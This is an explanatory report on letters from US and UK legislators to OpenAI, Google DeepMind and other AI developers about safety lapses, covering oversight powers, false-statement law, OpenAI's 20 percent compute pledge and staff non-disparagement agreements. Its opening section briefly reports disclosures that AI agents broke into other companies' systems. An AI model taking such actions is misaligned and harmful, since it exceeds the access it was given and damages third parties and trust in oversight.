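# Legislators' letters to AI developers over safety lapses, 2024 to 2026

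## What a legislator's letter can and cannot compel

Since 2024, members of the US Congress and the UK's parliaments have written to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, mainly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), to ask about reported safety lapses and broken promises. In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI about its safety testing and its treatment of staff who speak out. In August 2025, 63 UK parliamentarians signed a letter to Google DeepMind about its release of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. More letters followed in August 2026, after disclosures that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

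All of these are letters of inquiry, in which legislators ask a company questions that the letter itself does not oblige it to answer. Whether a letter is backed by legal power or only by publicity depends on who signs it and in what capacity.

### The steps in Congress

The US Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court has treated the power to investigate as part of the power to legislate, and each chamber has delegated it to committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Individual members do not hold this power. The steps below run from weakest to strongest, though a committee can skip some.

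| Step | Who controls it | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter from individual members | Any member, of either party | Nothing |
| Letter from a committee chair | The chair | Nothing yet, but the chair can go further |
| Request for a briefing or documents | Any member can ask; only a committee can follow up with force | Nothing; the company can negotiate |
| Official hearing | The committee, under its chair | Nothing if the committee only invites it |
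| Subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents) | In the House, usually the chair alone; in the Senate, usually the chair with the ranking member's consent | Comply, unless it has a valid legal ground for refusing |
| Contempt or a civil suit | Congress starts it; prosecutors and courts finish it | Face prosecution or a court order |

The majority party in each chamber fills the committee chairs, so members of the minority can ask for cooperation but not compel it. Even the ranking member, the senior minority member on a committee, cannot open an official investigation, call an official hearing or issue a subpoena (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, 2024). Once a chair has called a hearing, the minority has a limited right to bring its own witnesses, and in the House each committee member gets up to five minutes to question each witness.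 Because they could not call a hearing themselves, House Democrats who wanted AI executives under oath in August 2026 had to appeal to the Republican Speaker (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, 2026).

According to the Congressional Research Service, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs is the only full Senate committee whose chair can issue a subpoena without the ranking minority member's consent. The chair of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can also do so. Elsewhere in the Senate, a ranking member can hold up a subpoena to an AI company, but no ranking member on any committee can initiate one.

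Individual members can only seek voluntary cooperation and draw public attention. They can write to a company, hold unofficial hearings, publish staff reports, or ask the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency) to look into a matter. In a 1984 model recounted by the Congressional Research Service, political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress looks for problems itself, from "fire alarms", in which it relies on outsiders to raise them. The model was about oversight of federal agencies, but most of the letters to AI developers fit the fire-alarm category. For instance, the five senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 based their questions on newspaper reports.

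A letter from a committee chair may look much the same and ask for the same things, but the company's lawyers know that the chair can turn the request into a subpoena if the answer is poor (in most Senate committees, with the ranking member's agreement). Committees prefer not to go that far. According to the Congressional Research Service, staff calls, briefings and voluntary document requests make up most of the work of congressional investigations, and many recipients comply in part or in full. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Running Up That Hill*, advises clients that they can narrow a document request, hand over papers in batches and negotiate the deadline. It also warns that Congress has very wide latitude to publish what it receives and that confidentiality agreements are difficult to get. A company that has missed a letter's deadline may therefore be refusing or just negotiating,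 and an outsider often cannot tell which.

A hearing adds publicity and often an oath, while a subpoena adds a legal duty to comply. The subpoena's subject must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a legislative purpose, but courts read the second condition generously, requiring only that Congress could legislate on the subject. An inquiry into how AI companies test their models would seem to meet that condition easily, since Congress could regulate that testing. The recipient normally can't ask a court to block the subpoena in advance. It has to refuse to comply, then raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena.

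Enforcement is slow and mostly outside Congress's control. Wilfully refusing to comply with a congressional subpoena is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal to its chamber, which in practice votes on whether to refer the case to the Justice Department, and prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. A conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents. To get the documents, a chamber can authorise a civil suit seeking a court order, and a recipient who defies that order is in contempt of court. In theory, each chamber can also have its Sergeant at Arms detain a witness, but the Congressional Research Service finds no sign that either has done so since the 1930s.

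### When a false answer is a crime

A company breaks no law by ignoring a letter from individual legislators. Even lying in the reply may not break the main false-statement law.

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the body that receives it. The speaker need not be under oath, and courts have convicted corporations as well as people, as the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* explains.

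The offence is much narrower for Congress, though. Subsection (c), which the False Statements Accountability Act of 1996 added, limits it to two kinds of matter. The first is administrative matters, including claims for payment, procurement, personnel, and documents that a law or rule requires someone to submit to Congress. The second is any investigation or review conducted "pursuant to the authority of any committee, subcommittee ..." and consistent with House or Senate rules.

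In 1995 the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that a court was not a "department" or "agency" under the old section 1001, and several lower courts took this to mean that the law no longer covered statements to Congress either. The 1996 Act restored that coverage but deliberately left a gap. Congress wanted, among other things, to protect the free flow of submissions from constituents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*. Without the gap, a citizen who exaggerated in a letter to a senator might have risked prosecution. An earlier draft of the bill, printed in a House report, would have limited the investigative category to people supplying information in a "duly authorized investigation". The enacted wording differs, but it also ties the offence to an official inquiry.

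It is safer to assume that section 1001, the federal false-statements law, does not cover an AI company's reply to five senators, just as it seems not to cover a constituent's casual remarks. No law requires the company to file its reply, so the reply is hardly an administrative document. If the senators are writing on their own behalf, there is no committee investigation either. A prosecutor might argue that a senator's personal office counts as an "office of the Congress", but the inquiry would still have to be consistent with chamber rules, which do not authorise individual members to open official investigations. This is an inference from the statute's text, and a court could read it differently.

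The federal law against false statements covers a company's reply to a committee's investigation, even if the reply is voluntary and unsworn. So does the separate law against obstructing a congressional inquiry, which applies to inquiries by either chamber or a committee. Perjury requires an oath.

Even when lying in a reply is a crime, evasion usually is not. The Congressional Research Service notes that a conviction for concealment requires a legal duty to disclose, and that a fundamentally ambiguous question cannot support a conviction for a false answer. A company that skips a question, or answers a vague question vaguely, is therefore fairly safe legally. The wording of the original question matters a good deal when reading the replies.

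### The United Kingdom

A member of either House at Westminster can put a written question to a minister, who answers on the public record. The duty to answer falls on the minister, not any company. Written questions can still be useful because ministers answer for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, so members can ask what the institute did even when the developer will not say.

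The power to compel evidence belongs to select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs or peers that conduct inquiries. The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". They normally invite witnesses, but they can issue a formal order. Refusing an order or deliberately misleading a committee may be a contempt of the House, but the Commons has not fined or jailed anyone for contempt in more than a century. A committee also cannot enforce its order against a witness who stays abroad, so it could more easily compel Sir Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, than a chief executive in California. Unlike Congress, the Commons shares its committee chairs among the parties, so an opposition MP can lead an inquiry but still needs the committee's support to summon anyone.

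An open letter uses none of these formal powers. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), sent in August from the London address of PauseAI UK, carried the names of the 63 parliamentarians. PauseAI is a campaign group whose volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. No House or committee had ordered the letter, so it was not a parliamentary proceeding, and a company could leave it unanswered without defying anyone's authority. The signatories included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly, so no single chamber could have taken the matter up on behalf of them all. The letter did have signatories from more than ten parties and a specific promise to hold the company to.

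### The promises that the letters invoke

Legislators without a power to compel tend to reach for something the company has already said. Two sets of voluntary commitments come up repeatedly.

In the White House commitments of July 2023, leading AI companies made promises to the Biden administration on safety, security and trust. These included testing models before release, with outside experts taking part. The five U.S. senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 asked for documentation of how the company planned to meet these commitments, which they called "voluntary". The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, followed the White House ones in May 2024 at an international summit in South Korea. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed them, and they also cover testing and some openness about who does it.

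Neither set of commitments carries a penalty. Companies made them to governments, but no legislature turned them into law or assigned a regulator to enforce them. A legislator who cites one is accusing the company of breaking a promise rather than the law, and the company can often reply by disputing what the promise meant. In Google DeepMind's case, much of the dispute was over whether a model open to the public under the label "experimental" counted as "deployed".

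### An early precedent, and what research there is

The senators who wrote the best-known earlier letter had no such promises to cite. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a language model called LLaMA for download by approved researchers. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nine questions about the release and leak, and gave him until 15 June to answer. They asked what risk assessment Meta had carried out before the release, how many researchers it had let in, what it had done since to limit the damage, and whether it had trained the model on its users' data. With no pledge to hold Meta to, they compared it with a competitor and asked whether Meta could publish something like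 the system card (a document on a model's tests and risks) that OpenAI had issued for GPT-4.

The two men signed as chair and ranking member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and presented the letter as part of its work on AI. That put them in a stronger position than five senators writing in their own names, because a false answer would probably have fallen under section 1001 and they were the two people whose agreement a Senate subpoena usually needs. The letter was still only a request. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it and reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, in which experts worried that the letter could discourage open-source AI. It does not seem to have deterred Meta, which VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*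 described later that month as continuing with the same strategy.

One case cannot show how companies usually respond, and the relevant research is indirect. Brookings' *Member comments* draws on studies of the letters that members of Congress send to federal agencies about regulations, but agencies depend on Congress for their budgets and companies mostly do not. Other researchers have studied companies that testify, and they disagree about how testimony affects share prices. *A source of new information* identified 99 publicly traded firms that sent representatives to 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. It used an event study, which compares a share's return around a given date with the return otherwise expected, and found that the hearings hurt the firms' share prices. Ridge and colleagues, whose work is summarised in the University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit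 From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds*, examined Fortune 500 firms that testified between 2004 and 2014 and found positive returns afterwards. The different samples and periods may explain some of the conflict. Share prices also reflect only how investors judged an appearance, not whether the firm told the committee what it wanted to know.

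## July 2024: five senators question OpenAI about safety testing and its computing pledge

On 22 July 2024 five US senators sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twelve questions about the company's safety work, security and treatment of staff. Brian Schatz of Hawaii led the group, which included three fellow Democrats, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and Angus King of Maine, an independent (The Maine Wire, 2024). Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, but the senators did not write on behalf of any committee.

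### The reports behind the letter

The senators' footnotes listed their press sources, including a Washington Post article of 12 July about GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had launched in May. GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon) and deciding which safeguards they require.

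Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers then squeezed the evaluations into one week despite employees' complaints.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week and agreed that the timing was tight, but said a week was enough to complete them. He said the team had done dry runs beforehand and had lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already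 tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

Both sides confirmed that the testing took a single week, so that detail is fairly reliable. It is harder to judge whether a week was too short. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the report claimed that the tests had missed a danger. The White House commitments of 2023 set no minimum time for testing, so it is difficult to show that OpenAI broke them. In some ways, it is more worrying that the preparedness team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and recommends changes, that it would have limited time to do so. The fallback plan would have helped only if someone had spotted a problem in time.

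People who worked on safety were also leaving. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other groups. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than a week before the senators wrote, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, to a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

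The senators also drew on a 4 July New York Times report that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had never told the public. Their other sources dealt mostly with staff agreements and a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

### The twelve questions

The senators gave OpenAI until 13 August, about three weeks, to reply. They first asked whether it would honour its promise to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. Questions 2, 3 and 6 were about employment agreements and whistleblowers. The senators also asked whether staff had a way to raise safety and security concerns and whether anyone had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity (question 4), and how OpenAI would stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing its models and research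 (question 5).

The next three questions were about outside scrutiny. The senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it would involve such experts in its testing and governance, for instance on its safety committee. They also asked whether it would commit to giving US government agencies its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model like the ones behind ChatGPT) for safety testing before users get access. A footnote to the last question links to a Politico article about Rishi Sunak, who had until recently been Britain's prime minister, and AI testing by the UK's safety institute.

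In questions 10 and 11, the senators asked how OpenAI monitored its models after release, what misuse it had found, and whether it would publish assessments of the effects of models already in use. Finally, they asked for documentation of how it planned to meet the White House commitments.

Some of these questions are surprisingly indirect compared with the news reports. The senators did not ask how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o or who set the launch date. They cited the Post's report in a footnote to question 7, on whether independent experts can test systems before release, which OpenAI could have answered with a plain yes. Held had already told the Post that the company conducted "extensive internal and external" tests of GPT-4o. The senators were similarly indirect about the hack, asking what protections OpenAI had or planned but not why it had kept quiet about the breach.

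Question 10 was much more demanding. The senators asked what patterns of misuse OpenAI had observed, and how large a problem had to become before the company's monitoring was "highly likely" to catch it. A proper answer would have given outsiders some idea of how much harm could go unnoticed.

### What OpenAI answered

At first OpenAI responded in general terms. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company took its role in developing safe AI "very seriously", according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). OpenAI also posted several statements on X about its safety committee, Preparedness Framework and employment contracts. The Decoder described these statements as a possible response to the letter.

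The formal reply came on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. He said it would keep the 20 percent pledge and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. He also cited a new safety and security committee that was reviewing OpenAI's processes. Altman added some details on X on 1 August.

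In May, OpenAI had taken 15 days to answer a letter from Warner about deceptive AI content in elections. That reply, Makanju (2024), is on Warner's Senate website. The ratings below are based on published extracts and accounts of Kwon's July letter, not its full text. If a question is rated "Not in the extracts", Kwon may have answered it elsewhere in the letter. The table omits the questions on employment agreements and whistleblowers.

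| Question | What OpenAI said | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Will it honour the 20 percent pledge, and how? | It will, with a broad definition of safety work | Partly answered |
| 4. Can staff raise safety and security concerns? | They have ways to raise concerns | Partly answered |
| 4a. Have staff raised concerns about cybersecurity? | Nothing, according to a critic of the reply | Passed over |
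| 5. How does it prevent theft of its models? | Only a general assurance about safety protocols | Not in the extracts |
| 7. Can independent experts test systems before release? | Held had earlier mentioned external tests of GPT-4o | Not in the extracts |
| 8. Will it involve independent experts in testing and governance? | A safety and security committee is reviewing its processes | Partly answered |
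| 9. Will it give the government its next model to test? | Altman said on X that it was negotiating an agreement | Partly answered, outside the letter |
| 10. What misuse has it found, and what might it miss? | Nothing | Not in the extracts |
| 11. Will it publish assessments of models already in use? | Nothing | Not in the extracts |
| 12. How will it meet the White House commitments? | No documentation | Not in the extracts |

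The senators got the most from OpenAI on government access, although apparently not from Kwon. A few days after his reply, a critic listed question 9 among the important ones he had ignored. Altman provided some of the missing information in his post, writing that OpenAI had been working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on an agreement to provide "early access to our next foundation model". OpenAI and the institute signed a testing agreement later that August.

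It is unclear how much credit the senators deserve for the agreement. Altman's wording suggests that the talks were already under way, so the letter may only have prompted him to mention them sooner. The agreement was voluntary, and Altman said its purpose was to advance the science of evaluating AI. He did not say that OpenAI would delay a launch if the institute found a problem. Access is also of little use if the government has nobody to do the testing. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, later called reported plans for mass layoffs at the institute an alarming threat.

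The senators, who named the safety committee in question 8, wanted to know whether independent experts would sit on it or otherwise have a role. Kwon's statement that the committee is busy with a review leaves that open.

OpenAI's security answers also look thin. According to Bloomberg, Kwon told the senators that employees could raise concerns about safety practices. That addresses the first half of question 4 in general terms, but not whether employees had complained about cybersecurity or what the company had changed since the hack. A company has decent reasons not to publish the details of its defences, but OpenAI could still have said whether anyone had complained.

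OpenAI has since published more about its testing and monitoring, though not addressed to the senators. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company describes pre-release evaluations that include work with outside parties. It says it looks for misuse with classifiers (automated filters), rules, content review systems, and manual and automated analysis. This helps answer the first part of question 10, on OpenAI's monitoring practices. But the senators cannot learn from a list of methods what those methods caught or how much they would be likely to miss.

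In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) also published roughly the kind of documentation the senators had requested in question 12, but half a year after their deadline and for a different audience. It was an update on the company's voluntary commitments for an AI summit in Paris. In it, OpenAI said that it rates risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion and AI autonomy both before and after it applies safeguards, and that it was revising the Preparedness Framework.

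### The 20 percent pledge

The senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise on computing power. Kwon said yes, which seemed to be his clearest answer, but he, the senators and the original announcement each described a different promise.

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced Sutskever and Leike's new team. The company said it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people, and that it wanted to solve this problem, known as superintelligence alignment, within four years. For this work, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. Researchers need a lot of it to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with the teams that build products.

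The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. The senators left those words out and asked about "20 percent of its computing resources", which most readers would take to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI has. For a fast-growing company, that is a much larger amount.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and used 1,500 units over the next four years. The original wording would commit it to 20 units in total for safety research, while the senators' wording would commit it to 300. If OpenAI provided exactly 20 units, it would keep its original pledge while devoting only about 1.3 percent of the compute it used to safety research.

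| Who and when | 20 percent of what | For what | Units owed in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | 20 |
| The senators, 22 July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | 300 |
| Kwon, 31 July 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | At least 20 |
| Altman, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | At least 20 or at least 300 |

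Kwon returned to the smaller base, writing that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured". This is accurate, but readers could easily miss that "had secured" refers to July 2023, and he does not seem to have told the senators that their paraphrase was wrong. He also replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date. Altman posted the next day that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, according to the version NDTV embedded. Without the words "we had secured", his post is less clear and reads much more like the senators' version.

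The senators were not the only ones to misread the pledge. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told its newsletter readers in July 2023 that the new team would get "20% of OpenAI's compute". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept the full wording, but also quoted Leike's remark that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Bloomberg's report on Kwon's reply also described the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. OpenAI had ample opportunity to correct the misreading, which made its pledge look more generous.

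The senators also made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number. They asked what percentage of compute was going to safety research only if the company did not plan to honour the pledge, and Kwon said that it did plan to. They also asked what steps OpenAI was taking, but the published extracts contain none. A direct question about how much compute had gone to safety research since July 2023, and to which teams, would have been harder to avoid.

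The other dispute is over who was supposed to get the compute. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had always meant it to go to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". This mattered because the Superalignment team no longer existed. The critic who faulted the reply on question 9 at first called this gaslighting, since as far as he knew everyone, including people at OpenAI, had thought the compute was for that team. He later corrected himself, writing that OpenAI had promised the compute for the problem of superintelligence alignment and had said in the same announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute".

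The correction seems right to me as a reading of the text, but it only gets OpenAI halfway.

In the same announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. So other teams could use the promised compute, but only for superintelligence alignment. If OpenAI counts any safety work, it could meet the pledge largely with work it was already doing. In the invented example, it could satisfy Kwon's version of the promise by spending 5 units on superintelligence alignment and 15 on making ChatGPT safer, but this would fall well short of the original promise.

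There is also good evidence that the Superalignment team got little computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. The sources said leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, and that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Most said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. One said it had been there from the start. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike said publicly, under his own name, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

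This doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its word. The team lasted less than a year of a four-year pledge, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how the compute would be spread out. In the example, OpenAI could have planned to provide 5 units a year, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Under the second schedule, it could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 and still been on track. But if OpenAI had such a schedule, it apparently never told the team, which it then disbanded. The critic's revised view, which seems about right, was that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment even if the literal wording required nothing until 2027.

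### What came of it

Some observers thought from the start that the letter was too weak. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" and wanted Congress to hold hearings and investigate. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, welcomed the letter in the group's *US Senators Demand AI Safety Disclosure From OpenAI* (2024) but said only legislation would be enough.

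There is no public sign that the five senators jointly followed up with OpenAI on the questions it had skipped, or that a committee took up those questions. Warner was perhaps the best placed to pursue them, since the Intelligence Committee could plausibly be interested in foreign states stealing AI models. Staff continued to leave OpenAI. By late August 2024, nearly half of those working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

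OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for the compute it has spent on safety. The most specific number is from a New Yorker investigation, which found that the Superalignment team received 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That fits what Kahn's sources said, but it can be compared directly with the pledge only if it is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It also covers only one team, so it doesn't disprove Kwon's claim about safety work across the company. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which Tech Brew called vague. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027.

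## August 2024 onwards: lawmakers press OpenAI on agreements that could silence staff

Four of the twelve questions that the five senators sent OpenAI in July 2024 were about whether its staff could criticise or report the company without being punished. Two more letters on the subject followed within three weeks. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote on 8 August.

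### What the agreements did

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earned (or "vested") over time. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave, but under OpenAI's employment contract, departing staff would lose it unless they signed a general release giving up legal claims against the company. The release came with a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Vox reported these terms in May 2024.

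Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign the agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law would have given him little protection.

OpenAI may not have been able to enforce the promise. A commenter in the forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* thought it was unenforceable because a company generally can't impose new terms on someone without offering anything new in return. However, the commenter had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ. Even if the argument is right, an employee would have had to risk a large part of their savings to rely on it.

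Employees also had to worry that OpenAI could keep them from selling their equity. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff who wanted cash relied largely on tender offers, which are sales that the company arranges between shareholders and outside investors, and the concern was that OpenAI could decide who took part. For example, if a former researcher with $2 million in vested equity publicly criticised a product launch, OpenAI could let her keep the equity but exclude her from the next sale, leaving her no easy way to turn it into cash.

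A third problem was about reporting to the government. Anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. Their lawyer said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that his firm, KKC, had filed the complaint and then written to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July to press for an immediate investigation. After the letter leaked, the firm published its own account on 13 July, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described the client as "one or more" whistleblowers, so it is unclear how many people were behind the complaint.

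The whistleblowers made four allegations about the agreements:

- Staff promised not to disparage OpenAI, with no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

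The consent requirement is probably the most serious of these. An employee who wanted to report OpenAI would first have had to ask OpenAI for permission, which it could refuse, and it would then know who was complaining. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids companies to impede people from contacting the SEC about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Kohn called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law behind that rule, but he was speaking for his clients.

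The SEC was also poorly suited to handle complaints about AI safety, because it enforces securities law and rushing a model's safety tests is not obviously a securities violation. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made a similar point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

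### Three letters compared

In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, the five senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to commit to removing any other terms it could use to punish public critics, for example by keeping them out of tender offers. They noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed those rules itself.

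Grassley's staff had already spoken with OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records, so his letter publicly escalated a private request. Grassley (2024) asked three questions, with answers due by 15 August. He first asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each one. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome.

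The question about requests is clever because it tests whether the consent requirement mattered in practice. If OpenAI had refused even a few requests, that would be strong evidence for the whistleblowers. Zero requests would be harder to interpret, since employees may have had nothing to report or been too frightened to ask. Grassley also demanded all records of each request, including what the employee wanted to disclose. OpenAI would have had a fair reason to hesitate, because those records could identify people who had asked in confidence.

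Warren and Trahan wrote a week later, after reading OpenAI's reply to the five senators. Much of their letter, which Senator Warren's office (2024) published, consists of follow-up questions. Kwon had told the senators about an "Integrity Line", a hotline introduced in March 2024 for staff to raise concerns anonymously. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who made one.

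Kwon had also said that the employee handbook banned retaliation and told staff they could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which would take precedence if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. The handbook's permission gives limited reassurance to someone whose contract requires the company's consent to such reports, at least until OpenAI says that the handbook prevails.

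| Subject | Five senators, 22 July | Grassley, 1 August | Warren and Trahan, 8 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-disparagement | Will OpenAI stop enforcing permanent agreements? | Has it removed restrictive terms? Copies of new agreements | Copies of the notices to staff and the updated documents |
| Tender offers | Will it give up terms it could use to punish critics? | No question | No question |
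| Reports to government | No direct question | How many requests from staff, and did it allow them? | Does the handbook or the contract prevail? |
| Internal complaints | What are the channels, and to whom do they report? | No question | How many hotline reports, and what came of them? |
| SEC investigations | No question | How many, why and with what outcome? | No question |
| Altman's conflicts of interest | No question | No question | What is the policy, and has he had to sell or step aside? |
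| Deadline | 13 August | 15 August | 22 August |

Warren and Trahan also asked whether products could skip OpenAI's safety review. They cited a New York Times report that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved it. They asked for every case in which a product had bypassed safety protocols, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto.

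Warren and Trahan also raised concerns about Altman's personal investments. The Wall Street Journal had valued them at $2.8 billion or more, including stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. He controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit, for example, and his stake gained $69 million when Reddit's shares rose on news of a deal with OpenAI. He had also put more than $1 million into Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren and Trahan argued that such stakes could give him a reason to release products quickly. They requested the company's conflict-of-interest policy and a list of any investigations by its audit committee, and asked whether anyone had required him to sell holdings or withdraw from decisions.

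The link between these investments and the treatment of whistleblowers is somewhat weak. Warren and Trahan offered no evidence that Altman had silenced anyone because of his investments, though a chief executive with outside interests may have more reason to want critics quiet.

Kwon's reply did address the senators' question about government testing, though a critic had accused him of ignoring it. In their letter, Warren and Trahan quote him as saying that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. They also asked whether the institute would be able to delay or stop a release, which the senators had not asked.

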